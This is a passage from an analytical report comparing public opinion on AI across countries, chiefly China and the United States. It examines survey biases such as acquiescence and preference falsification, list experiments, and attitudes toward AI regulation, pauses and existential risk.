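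| | Don't always trust AI tools but use them | Trust AI tools and don't check | Agreed with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 79% | 52% | 31–52% |
| India | 67% | 63% | 30–63% |
| United States | 49% | 23% | 0–23% |

The lowest possible figure for China is above the highest possible figure for the United States, so agreeing with both statements was certainly more common in the Chinese sample. The statements don't strictly contradict each other, since someone could distrust AI tools on medical questions but accept their translations unchecked. Still, it is odd that so many people described themselves both ways, and a habit of agreeing is a plausible explanation for some of them.

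At most 40% of Chinese respondents can have been agreeing with everything out of habit, because only 40% agreed that AI products make them nervous. If all of those 40% were agreeing out of habit, then (85 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 75% of the other respondents see more benefits than drawbacks, which is still about twice the US figure. If only 15% were agreeing out of habit, the corrected figure would be 82%, close to the original 85%.

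Ipsos did not make this calculation, which is simple arithmetic on its percentages. It assumes that the remaining respondents are giving their real opinions and that the people removed hold much the same mix of opinions as everyone else. If all the people removed actually thought the drawbacks were greater, the optimists would be 45% of the sample, which is still above 38%.

The formula also covers a milder habit, in which people who really disagree with a statement still say they agree some fixed fraction of the time, whatever the statement. That fraction can't exceed 40% either, because otherwise more people would have said they were nervous than did. The comparison is cautious because it uses the uncorrected US figure of 38%, which any correction for acquiescence would lower.

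The bound fails if people agree selectively, accepting praise of AI but denying that it makes them nervous. That would be politeness or preference falsification rather than acquiescence, and the nervousness question wouldn't detect it.

Coverage and acquiescence could both affect the results. The table below applies the earlier coverage assumption, then the largest possible acquiescence, then both together. The last row assumes that people outside the sample are as prone to acquiesce as people in it.

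| Assumption | China, more benefits than drawbacks | Lead over the United States |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 85% | 47 points |
| 40% of adults stand at 50% | 71% | 33 points |
| 40% acquiescence | 75% | 37 points |
| Both | 52% | 14 points |

The gap shrinks to 14 points only with an invented figure and the maximum amount of acquiescence, and China is still ahead. The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction.

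### Does "AI" mean the same thing everywhere?

People who answer sincerely and use the scale in the same way may still be thinking of different things. Gallup began its trial interviews by asking participants what AI meant to them. Lau and Nugroho report that participants generally mentioned chatbots and often left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems businesses use to make predictions. Some South Africans used "ChatGPT" as a name for AI tools in general.

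Gallup's abstract description of AI, as enabling computers to do things that usually require human thinking, confused people more than it informed them. The final questionnaire instead lists common uses, such as writing text, making images and answering questions, and names AI tools familiar in each country. This probably makes the question easier to understand, but people in different countries may be judging different products.

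The interviews included people who used AI and people who had only heard of it. Many non-users gave reasoned answers, and one in India explained that AI tools improve with more training data. So a survey needn't exclude people just because they have never used a chatbot, which matters in countries where most people haven't.

Interviews with 48 people can reveal a misunderstanding but not how common it is, and none took place in China or the United States. Gallup planned to use its 2026 survey to check whether the definition works equally well across more than 140 countries. Older results are also hard to compare with new ones because what people picture as AI has changed. The 2019 World Risk Poll described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions", which probably made people think of something more independent than a chatbot.

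If people everywhere now think mainly of chatbots, their answers may be more comparable between countries. Even an opinion of a chatbot can include fears about dangerous AI. One South African participant proudly called ChatGPT his company's 15th employee, but also feared it would kill people because it knows their weaknesses.

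## Do people in authoritarian states say what they think about AI?

People sometimes misstate their views because of social pressure, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. This could inflate the figures for Chinese optimism even in a perfect sample of people with no habit of agreeing with survey statements. Experiments on political questions suggest that falsification is common in China, though they may well exaggerate how common. It is much less clear that people there have the same reasons to hide their views on AI.

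### What people think and what they say

Shen and Truex (2020), in *In Search of Self-Censorship*, summarise Kuran's account. A person's private preference is her real opinion, and her public preference is the opinion she expresses. The private preference is more or less fixed at any given moment, but she can choose the public one. She falsifies her preference if she voices support for a government she privately dislikes. Shen and Truex treat a survey interview as a public setting, so on their view polls record only public preferences. They use "self-censorship" for the slightly different case of someone who has an opinion but answers "don't know".

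Kuran used the idea to explain why communist governments that had looked secure collapsed so quickly around 1989. People who hide their discontent from the state also hide it from one another, so nobody knows how widespread it is, and once a few people speak out, many others may follow. If Chinese optimism about AI were feigned in this way, it could turn into open opposition very quickly, and earlier polls would not have shown the change coming.

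Falsification could affect answers about AI through fear, through a wish for social approval, or through AI's standing as a national project.

Fear is the most familiar reason people in authoritarian states might not say what they think. In *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, Truex (2025) describes a typical respondent, who gets a link on her phone and answers political questions without learning who the researchers are or whether the government can see her answers. Truex has never heard of anyone getting into trouble over a survey answer, but respondents can't be sure they won't. In *The Autocratic Trust Bias*, Tannenberg (2017) examined the answers of more than 80,000 people in 36 African countries, some of whom believed that their government had commissioned the survey. Fear of the government biased answers about the relationship between citizens and the state in the more autocratic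 countries, but not in the more democratic ones. The evidence from China is less consistent. In an experiment that Shen and Truex cite, people did not give more politically correct answers when researchers told them that the survey had links to the Communist Party.

People may hide their views to win social approval, even when they don't fear the state. *Reputational Self-Censorship*, a study of political talk on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, defines the term as withholding genuine views for fear of sanctions from fellow citizens. Survey respondents may also give the answer they think is expected. Truex quotes the economist Yasheng Huang, who has run many surveys in China and warns that people sometimes try to guess the "standard" answer. Social pressure exists in democracies too, and an American whose friends all dislike AI may play down how much she enjoys using it. If many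 Americans do this, the true gap in AI optimism between the two countries is smaller than the published one.

AI is also a national project in China. Zilan Qian writes in Asterisk that official accounts of the country's history teach that those who fall behind get beaten, and that technology saves a nation from humiliation. In January 2026, state media remade a hopeful 1999 pop song that celebrated Windows 98 into one about robots. A respondent who has absorbed these messages might hear a question about the benefits of AI as a question about loyalty. But she might also be proud of Chinese AI and mean what she says.

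### Counting opinions without asking for them

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any of them revealing it. Suppose researchers want to know how many people think AI has more benefits than drawbacks. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. The control group sees four harmless statements, perhaps about food or hobbies, and each person reports only how many they agree with. The treatment group sees the same four statements plus the one about AI.

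If the control group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the treatment group with 2.7, the added statement must account for the difference:

share holding the view = 2.7 − 2.1 = 0.6, or 60%

If 85% agree with the same statement when researchers ask directly, the experiment suggests that 25 points of that 85% are concealment.

The protection has a price in precision. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the number of statements people agree with, the 95% margin of error is:

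1.96 × √(1²/1,000 + 1²/1,000) ≈ 0.088, or about 9 points

The estimate of 60% therefore has a margin of 9 points (51% to 69%), whereas a direct question to 1,000 people would have a margin of about 2 points. The experiment could detect a 25-point gap between what people say and what they think, but not a 5-point gap. Halving its margin would take four times as many people.

Researchers pick harmless statements that few people would accept together, because a respondent in the treatment group who agrees with all five reveals that she agrees with the sensitive one. They also avoid statements an outsider could check. An earlier list experiment within the World Values Survey in China found no falsification, but it included items such as attending a sports match once a week. Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, argue that such items made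 respondents feel less anonymous. They add that interviewers in face-to-face surveys have seen people count the items on their fingers.

### Results from China

Carter and colleagues ran two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, in June and November 2020, using quotas to match the samples to the 2010 census on age, gender, income and province. Respondents answered direct questions about statements, then saw the same statements in lists with three harmless ones.

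| Statement | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| I support Xi Jinping's leadership | about 95% | 65–70% |
| The government works for the people and responds to their needs | 90–94% | about 65% |
| China's system of government is better than any other I can think of | 85–89% | just over 50% |
| I would not protest, because I am afraid of the consequences | 8% | nearly 40% |

The article gives the average overstatement of support as 28.5 points in its introduction and 25.5 in its conclusion. Either figure is about double the 14 points that an earlier review of 21 studies found for authoritarian governments generally. Carter and colleagues think the true overstatement may be larger, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list-based question either.

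Other studies found less self-censorship. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) used list experiments in an online survey to ask four common questions about support for the regime, and found self-censorship of 16 to 22 points. (Truex gives the later published figure as 24.5 to 26.5%.) *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) measured trust in central and local government and, according to Carter and colleagues, found a gap of only 5 to 14 points. Nicholson and Huang also measured self-monitoring, a personality trait that researchers use to study the wish to make a good impression, and found that it influenced overreporting only for trust in the central government. The wish for social approval therefore seems to distort only some political answers.

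Careless answers could produce part of the pattern in the table. A person who picks a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four, a difference of 0.5. Careless respondents therefore pull every list estimate towards 50%, which lowers a true 95% and raises a true 8%. But about 60% of respondents would have to answer at random to lower the estimate of support for Xi from 95% to 67%. Carter and colleagues left out the fastest and slowest tenth of respondents, and their results hardly changed when they also excluded people who seemed inattentive, so carelessness probably explains only a small part of the pattern.

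### The case that lists overstate concealment

Research on Russia raises a more serious objection. In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) used list experiments in early 2015 and found that about 80% of respondents supported Vladimir Putin, within 10 points of the figure from direct questioning. They concluded that his popularity was mostly genuine. Carter and colleagues use this result as the baseline when they describe falsification in China as nearly three times the Russian rate.

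In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the Russian experiments in 2020 and 2021 and found that the gap had grown to between 9 and 23 points. The increase may reflect greater repression, but they also ran placebo experiments using figures whom Russians have no obvious reason to fear criticising, including the late Cuban leader Fidel Castro.

| Politician | Date | Asked directly | List experiment | Difference in points |
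|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | January 2015 | 86% | 79–81% | 5–7 |
| Castro | 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin | June 2021 | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Leonid Brezhnev, Soviet leader | June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Pavel Grudinin, Communist candidate | June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |

Measured support for Castro and Brezhnev fell as much as support for Putin did when respondents were asked using lists. A fifth of Russians probably weren't pretending to like Castro, so the drop more likely reflects artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount that grows with the length of the list. Frye and colleagues lean towards thinking that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested, although they can't rule out some falsification. They write that without Castro and Brezhnev as placebos, they might have made strong and possibly very wrong claims.

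The undercounting was worse when the lists contained statements instead of names. In June 2022, Castro's support fell by 14 points in a list of politicians and by 31 points in a list of statements. This matters for China because Carter and colleagues used lists of statements, and the main text of their article reports no placebo. If Chinese respondents undercount as Russians do, the entire 25- to 29-point gap in support for the government could be an artefact.

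It probably isn't all artefact. The Russian surveys were face-to-face and the Chinese ones online, so the amount of undercounting may differ. Undercounting can also only lower estimates, so it can't explain the last row of the Chinese table, where the estimate rose from 8% to nearly 40%. But the direct question behind that row went only to people who had said they would not protest, and it made them choose between fear and support for government policy as their reason. Someone with both reasons could name only one, but in the list experiment she could agree that fear kept her at home.

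### People who decline to answer

Shen and Truex avoid lists altogether. They used the World Values Survey to compare how often people skip political questions with how often they skip harmless ones:

self-censorship index = non-response on questions about the regime − non-response on other questions

The questions about the regime cover confidence in the government, how democratic the country is and respect for human rights. The others cover confidence in television, trust in other people and satisfaction with life. Subtracting the rate for the other questions allows for people who have few opinions or find surveys difficult.

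The average index was only slightly higher in authoritarian countries (2.2 percentage points) than in full democracies (1.4), and most authoritarian countries fell within the normal range for democracies. China was an exception, with some of the highest scores in all three of its most recent surveys (2001, 2007 and 2012). Truex estimates that roughly 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their views of the regime. The true figure could be higher, because confidence in television is a somewhat sensitive subject where the state controls the broadcasters, and because the index misses people who lie without hesitating.

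The index was close to zero in Singapore and Thailand, two Southeast Asian countries where people tend to be hopeful about AI. If Singaporeans and Thais answer questions about their governments fairly freely, they have little reason to hide what they think of AI. But Shen and Truex warn that the harshest governments don't allow such surveys.

Studies disagree about which Chinese citizens conceal their views most. This matters because the Ipsos sample in China is more urban and affluent than the country's population. Shen and Truex found more self-censorship among older, poorer, rural and less educated people, and almost none beyond the Western norm among those born in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Robinson and Tannenberg found it most common among the wealthy, urban and young. In the surveys by Carter and colleagues, neither wealth nor urban residence was consistently related to support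 for the government, whether they asked directly or used list experiments. Both studies that compared men and women found more self-censorship among women, which is about the only point of agreement.

### Is AI a dangerous subject?

These experiments all concern leaders and governments. Applying their results to AI means assuming that people find it about as risky to call AI harmful as to say they don't support Xi Jinping.

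The AI surveys give some reason to doubt that Chinese respondents feel obliged to praise AI. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 40% of them said that AI products made them nervous, and 79% said they used AI tools without always trusting them. In the survey that Qian cites, about half expected AI to replace jobs. People under pressure to praise AI would presumably have admitted less. By contrast, hardly anybody gave an unfavourable answer to the questions about Xi and his government. People may still feel freer to mention nervousness, which sounds like a personal weakness, than to say that a national project does more harm than good.

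The Ipsos survey has no results for mainland China on two items, AI in national defence and AI in political advertisements. If political sensitivity is the reason, the pollster, its local partner or an official judged these subjects too risky and the general questions about benefits and feelings safe enough. That would be weak evidence that AI itself was not taboo, but not direct evidence about the respondents, who may draw the line elsewhere. The published Chinese results also omit the topics on which fear would matter most, and these are more closely related to international security than questions about consumer products.

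High optimism in democracies is better evidence that such optimism can be sincere. In the same survey, 80% of Indian respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, and 74% of South Koreans said that AI excited them. The Indian sample was affluent, and any country may have social pressures, but we can explain both figures without assuming that people were afraid to answer honestly. The same is true of China's 85%, which is only five points above India's, though similar figures may have different causes.

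A comparison of mainland China with Hong Kong holds more of the culture constant. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* reports on an online survey of nearly 32,000 people in 33 markets in July and August 2025, which asked how serious a problem the dangers of AI were. Among members of Generation Z, the youngest adults, the shares answering "very serious" included:

| Market | "Very serious" |
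|---|---|
| United States | 40% |
| India | 40% |
| South Korea | 21% |
| Hong Kong | 19% |
| Mainland China | 13% |
| Italy | 13% |
| Japan | 12% |

Hong Kong's figure is six points higher than mainland China's, as we would expect if fear were holding the mainland figure down, but the difference may be chance. The average sample was about 970 people, and if a quarter of them belonged to Generation Z, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6.5 points. Hong Kong is also an imperfect control, because its residents have lived under a strict national security law since 2020 and may also be guarded. Even if the six points are real and entirely due to concealment on the mainland, they account for under a quarter of the 27-point difference from the United States. Italy and Japan, both democracies, are level with mainland China, which shows that young people can give such answers without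 fearing the state.

Interviews show more clearly how caution works. *Which AI do you trust?*, published in Melbourne Asia Review, draws on interviews with 20 regular AI users in Shanghai between January and March 2025. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese tools such as Doubao and DeepSeek to American ones, and seldom gave technical reasons. A schoolteacher said using Doubao was like supporting her own team, and that she was proud "that we have our own AI". An office worker preferred her data to stay in China, where she could at least complain to someone if it leaked.

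Some of the same people were wary of the Chinese state. A graduate student used DeepSeek for most things but turned to ChatGPT to complain about her university, because the Chinese government wouldn't find out. A lawyer said that Chinese chatbots gave template answers when he asked about the government's shortcomings, so he found ChatGPT more trustworthy. Another student didn't fully trust Chinese AI because it sometimes seemed to hide things.

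These users chose their words and their software according to who might be listening, as Kuran's theory predicts. Someone who does that with a chatbot could also do it in a survey. Yet they openly told a researcher that Chinese AI was evasive or filtered, so they seem to have thought it was dangerous to discuss politics but not to criticise AI. Twenty volunteers in Shanghai can't show how common either attitude is, and people who were afraid to talk about AI would not have volunteered.

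### Optimism as learned adaptation

Qian's essay offers an explanation in which people mean what they say. It builds on what the anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the "last bus" mentality, which followed the layoffs of the 1990s. Many people thought those who failed to find new work were to blame for their misfortune, and concluded that no one, perhaps not even the state, would rescue people who missed the next change.

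On this account, AI is the latest in a series of skills that people have rushed to learn. Around 2000, crowds filled stadiums to shout English phrases together, and in the late 2010s people turned to coding. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install the AI agent OpenClaw for them. Qian compares this to mobile payment, which people adopted for its convenience but also because they could hardly buy anything without it. A survey question with two possible answers can't distinguish someone who adopts AI out of necessity from an enthusiast.

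In Kuran's terms, the reluctant adopter's private and public preferences are the same. A list experiment would not reveal a different view, because she believes that AI is beneficial, or at least that she can't risk missing out on it. The argument therefore changes how to interpret the gap but not its size. She might not object to slower AI development if she thought it possible, whereas a real enthusiast would.

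The OpenClaw queues count against the idea that Chinese enthusiasm is mainly obedience, because the government had warned several times about the software's security. They don't help much to distinguish adaptation from plain enthusiasm, since people also queue for things they like. Asterisk's essay relies on history and examples and doesn't test its explanation against a rival one. It also acknowledges that many Chinese people, especially those who prospered in the 1990s, are probably sincere enthusiasts.

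The Chinese story looks less unusual when compared with other countries. In South Korea, too, most people find AI exciting and most expect it to reduce the number of jobs. South Koreans may have learned a similar lesson from the layoffs after the 1997 financial crisis, but if so, the lesson doesn't depend on Communist Party rhetoric or censorship. Americans are about as likely as South Koreans to expect job losses but are far less enthusiastic about AI. Qian's explanation is that Americans still think someone can steer or stop the change. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by asking people in a survey whether they would slow AI down if they could.

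### How far could falsification shrink the gap?

The table adjusts the Chinese figure of 85% from the Ipsos survey for the amounts of concealment found in political surveys, and leaves the American figure of 38% unchanged.

| Source of the assumption | Points concealed | China, corrected | Lead over the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholson and Huang, lowest | 5 | 80% | 42 points |
| Average for authoritarian governments | 14 | 71% | 33 points |
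| Robinson and Tannenberg, highest in 2018 | 22 | 63% | 25 points |
| Carter and colleagues, higher average | 28.5 | 56.5% | 18.5 points |
| Carter and colleagues, largest drop for one statement | about 35 | 50% | 12 points |

China stays ahead in every row. For the gap to vanish, more than half of the 85% of Chinese respondents who said that AI has more benefits than drawbacks (47 points) would have to be hiding the opposite view. Even taken at face value, the list experiment implies that about three in ten of those who said they support Xi Jinping were hiding their real view.

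The lower rows are probably too pessimistic. They rest on the assumption that AI is at least as sensitive a topic as the country's leader or political system, and they are not adjusted for undercounting. A correction of 5 to 15 points fits the evidence better, although this range is a judgement and was not measured in any experiment described here. Fear of the state should hardly affect answers in India, South Korea and Japan, and should have little effect in Singapore and Thailand.

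Falsification matters more when combined with the weaknesses of the sample. The earlier allowance for people outside the sample put China at 71%. If 14 points of that were due to concealment, China would be at 57%, still 19 points ahead of the United States. If 28.5 points were, China would be at 42.5%, and the difference between the two countries would be too small to support an argument.

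## Do optimistic publics worry less about danger or want fewer rules?

Optimistic publics don't seem to want fewer rules for AI, though some worry less about its dangers. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 86% of respondents in China and 82% in the United States said that products and services using AI should have to disclose it, even though the two samples were 47 points apart on whether such products have more benefits than drawbacks. A habit of agreeing with survey statements could account for some of the Chinese 86%. But even if 40% of the Chinese sample agreed with everything, the maximum consistent with the answers about nervousness, 77% of the others would still favour disclosure.

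Optimists don't necessarily expect to gain personally either. In the same survey, 52% of Chinese workers thought AI was likely to replace their job within five years, compared with 25% of American workers.

### Optimism and tolerance of risk

Risk tolerance is a willingness to accept some chance of disaster in return for benefits. A person can be optimistic about AI without being risk tolerant, just as someone can love flying and still want strict aircraft inspections.

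High hopes can still affect which safety measures people accept, because some measures delay the benefits. Suppose a government proposes to pause AI development for a year. Someone who weighed the costs and benefits coldly would support the pause if

*r* × *p* × *L* > *B*

Here *p* is the chance of a disaster, *L* is the harm it would do, *r* is the share of that chance the pause would remove, and *B* is the benefit lost by waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 2%, *L* is 1,000 and *r* is one half. The left side, which is the expected harm the pause would prevent, is then 10. Someone who expects to lose benefits worth 5 will support the pause, and someone who expects to lose 20 will oppose it, even though they agree about the danger. Both will support a disclosure rule that sacrifices almost no benefits.

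Few people reason this way, but the inequality suggests that hopeful and worried publics would agree about rules that barely slow AI down and disagree about rules that slow it significantly.

### Support for regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg's online survey of 14,239 people is the best comparison of attitudes to AI regulation that includes China. The researchers asked respondents to rate their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7. They also showed each person nine pairs of hypothetical proposals about AI at work, in policing or in war, and asked which proposal in each pair the person preferred. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or people's safety, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers assigned these features at random so that they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

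| Country | AI requires regulation (mean, 1–7) | Preference for safety over innovation | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Weakest, may be chance | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Moderate | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Moderate | International |
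| India | 4.77 | Modest | International |

China's lead over the United States in the first column is only 0.19 points, and response style could explain it. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which the researchers also attributed to response style. But the distortion would have to be much larger for Chinese people to actually want clearly less regulation than Americans.

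The choices between proposals avoid this problem, since respondents can't agree with both. Across the seven countries, a proposal aimed at safety was about 12 points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation. The preference in China was weak enough that a difference as large as the one found there would appear about 7% of the time by chance if there were no real preference. It was statistically significant without the survey weights, so Chinese respondents probably do prefer safety, but only slightly. This fits the prediction fairly well, since the Chinese public wants rules but is less willing than the American or British public to choose safety over innovation.

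India fits the pattern less well. Its support for regulation was the lowest of the seven, though still above the midpoint of the scale. This figure is also less reliable than the others. The Indian sample included few people with little education, so the pollster counted some respondents up to 17 times to compensate. More than half of the Indian respondents also failed a check on whether they had read a question carefully.

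A larger survey, the 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, also found support for regulation. Melbourne Business School reports that 70% of respondents thought AI regulation was necessary, including majorities in almost all the countries. Only 43% thought their country's laws were adequate. Half of the respondents in emerging economies believed the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, so many people must have believed this and still wanted regulation.

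### Students at two elite universities

In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, asked more detailed questions about danger to 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the two most prestigious universities in China. They recruited through online platforms open only to current students and paid each respondent between 3 and 20 yuan (about $0.40 to $2.80). The students' opinions are interesting because many graduates of these universities will become influential, but the students are hardly typical of Chinese people. Their answers are also more than two years old, and AI has changed a lot since then.

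Corvino and Li borrowed much of their wording from American polls, so the table lists their results beside the American ones. The American figures come from several polls of adults in 2022 and 2023.

| Question | Chinese students | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% agree | (not given) |
| Government should regulate AI | 85% agree | 55–82% in favour |
| Pause large AI systems for at least six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51–61% for, 19–25% against |
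| Worry little or not at all about AI in daily life | 49% | 72% |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agree | 44% think it likely |

The students were at least as keen on regulation as Americans were, but much less keen on a pause. The Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation run by Zeng Yi, found a similar contrast in another Chinese sample. According to Corvino and Li, 27% of respondents supported a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, while 91% wanted a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance.

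The row on daily life shows the opposite pattern from the rest of the table. American adults were less worried than the Chinese students about AI's effects on their own lives, though a larger share of them thought it could threaten humanity. The difference may partly reflect timing, since most of the American polls were taken about a year before the student survey.

The students put misaligned AI last in a list of likely causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults also put AI last when answering a nearly identical question, so the ranking does not seem to reflect a distinctively Chinese lack of concern. Existential risk ranked much higher when the students compared only the risks of AI. It came second by first-choice votes, behind surveillance or loss of privacy, and third when Corvino and Li counted the full rankings, behind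 misinformation as well.

60.7% disagreed with the statement "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 25.7% agreed. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements out of habit, can't explain this result because it would have increased agreement. The statement's weakness is that students who think AI will be unsafe whether or not the two countries cooperate would also disagree with it.

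Corvino and Li add that the Chinese government says it wants both regulation and cooperation, and that students had to give their WeChat IDs (accounts on China's main messaging app) to be paid. Some students may have given the approved answer. The low figure for AI as a threat to humanity is harder to explain that way, because the question has little to do with the Communist Party.

Students at elite universities may also be less worried about AI than the general public in both countries. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two earlier American polls on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2023, 70% of voters agreed, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. If Tsinghua students are likewise less worried than the Chinese public, comparing them with the whole American public makes the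 two countries look further apart than they are.

### Catastrophe, a pause and a treaty

Surveys in which Chinese and American adults answered the same question about extinction or a treaty are hard to find. The closest substitute on danger in general is the GlobeScan survey, in which 13% of young people in China called the dangers of AI very serious, compared with 39% in Indonesia and 40% in both India and the United States.

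So young people in two countries known for their enthusiasm about AI are about as alarmed as young Americans. However, the question doesn't specify the dangers, so a respondent worried about scams or unemployment could give the same answer as one worried about extinction.

Jungherr and colleagues measured perceived benefits and perceived risks with separate sets of questions because a person may see a lot of both. This is useful for comparing Germany and France, which both averaged 4.25 out of 7 for benefits, while France scored 5.43 for risks and Germany 4.91. France also scored higher on the statement about unchecked AI as an existential threat, at 5.65 compared with 5.03 for Germany.

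Part of the difference comes from translation. The French statement says uncontrolled AI development *could* pose existential threats, whereas the German one says it *will*, which is harder to agree with. On the risk of losing control over our lives, where the wording matches closely, the French average was 5.31 and the German 5.05. The French still appear more worried, but the gap is about half as large as in the overall scores.

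Fear of losing control is also common in the 2026 Public First poll, which covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, though not China. GZERO Media (2026) reports that many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control", and that just over a third of all respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

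The same poll contains the strongest evidence against the idea that hopeful publics resist slowing AI development. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* quotes Public First as finding majority support for a pause "in nearly every country". The countries that leaned most towards hope were Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil. Unless all four were among the few exceptions, a majority in at least one of them wanted a pause. However, people may like the idea of a pause without having considered its downsides.

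In polls, very large majorities of Americans support control over advanced AI. The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI oversight, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 84% wanted Congress to ensure that someone addresses the risk of losing control. Republicans and Democrats differed by only five points on the off switch. However, the poll asked people to agree or disagree with statements, a format that encourages people to agree, and few people will object to an off switch. Support for government oversight in the same poll ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording.

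Most of those voters preferred measures for safe deployment to an outright ban on AI, according to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). But in a poll published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

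American pessimism about AI seems to stem more from everyday harms than from fear of catastrophe. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that the public worried most about misinformation, job losses and data privacy, and that fewer people worried about dangers to human civilisation. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll in which 71% thought AI was developing too quickly and economic fairness was a central concern. Many Americans would probably accept a treaty on superintelligence, but they would ask for other things first.

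American opinion on agreements with China depends on what they would involve. Corvino and Li cite a 2023 poll in which 59% of American voters supported a deal with China to ban AI in drone warfare and 20% opposed it. In another poll a few weeks earlier, 71% disapproved of the chip company Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China. Many people evidently favour both a mutual limit and an American advantage.

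The preferences Lundgren and Tallberg found for national or international rules don't follow optimism either. People in hopeful India and less hopeful Britain both preferred international rules. China and the United States were the only countries where people didn't. They are at opposite ends of the Ipsos results, but both are leading AI powers. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with trade and environmental politics, where public preferences also follow a country's competitive position. Overall, support for international rules was strongest for AI in war, the subject on which rivals would find it hardest to agree.

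People who prefer international rules may also disagree about who should write them. In its 25-country survey, Pew Research Center found that more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China.

### Why are some publics more hopeful?

Commentators have offered several explanations for the attitude gap, and the evidence behind them is uneven.

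People who have seen new technology arrive together with rising incomes may expect AI to do the same. Poorer countries tend to be more hopeful, which fits this explanation, and GZERO Media reports that optimism in developing countries often goes with an expectation that AI will bring growth and opportunity. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that the preference for safety is weak in China and India because people there want growth based on technology, but their experiment didn't test this. Most of the cross-national data cover how rich a country is now, not how quickly its people became richer. South Korea and Israel, both rich and hopeful, could help separate the two, because South Korea at least grew very fast within living memory.

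Chinese workers are about twice as likely as American workers to expect to lose their jobs to AI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of unemployment explained American pessimism. The argument in Asterisk that the layoffs of the 1990s taught Chinese workers to adapt is commentary and includes no cross-national test. Americans may also lose more when they lose a job, such as health insurance, but a researcher would have to show that people with more to lose are more pessimistic.

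People may worry less about a powerful technology if they trust their government to control it. Stanford HAI reports that 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States and a cross-national average of 54%. But these figures don't show that trust reduces worry. People who like AI may give their government credit for it, and a general good mood would raise both trust and optimism about AI. The measure is also less reliable in China, where people may overstate their trust in the government. And trust doesn't always prevent worry, since young Indonesians in the GlobeScan survey were worried despite their country's high trust.

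Using AI more might make people more optimistic about it. Stanford HAI puts the share of employees who use AI at work above 80% in both India and China, and people who had heard a lot about AI were more excited in many of the countries Pew surveyed. But Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* compares surveys in 17 countries since 2022 and finds that adoption rose markedly while trust in AI fell and worry grew, which counts against this explanation. Low use also can't explain much of the pessimism in rich countries, because a separate survey of 21 countries by Ipsos for Google (2026) found that more than half of respondents in 20 of them had used an AI application in the past year. Enthusiasts may take up AI sooner, and the people who follow, some of them because their employer insists, may like it less.

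People who are unhappy with the status quo may welcome a technology that promises change, while people who are content have something to lose from upheaval. This could explain hope about AI in poorer countries, but it is speculation. It also doesn't fit the United States well, where many people are both unhappy with the state of the country and pessimistic about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg asked respondents how satisfied they were with the economy, so researchers could use their data to check whether dissatisfied people are more willing to take risks with AI.

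Some cross-national data support growth, trust and adoption as explanations for optimism, but they mostly show which countries resemble one another and don't establish why a particular person is hopeful. Inferring individual causes from national averages is known as the ecological fallacy. Relationships within countries can also differ from those between them. Lundgren and Tallberg found that, within countries, people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it, yet China had the highest support for regulation despite its low concern. Individual trust in government, often used to explain why the Chinese public accepts regulation, had no clear relationship with support for it.

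The small number of countries is another limit. With seven countries, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 32 countries the threshold falls to about 0.35, but income, growth, age and political system tend to vary together, and 32 cases are too few to separate all their effects.

### Hope and concern as separate scales

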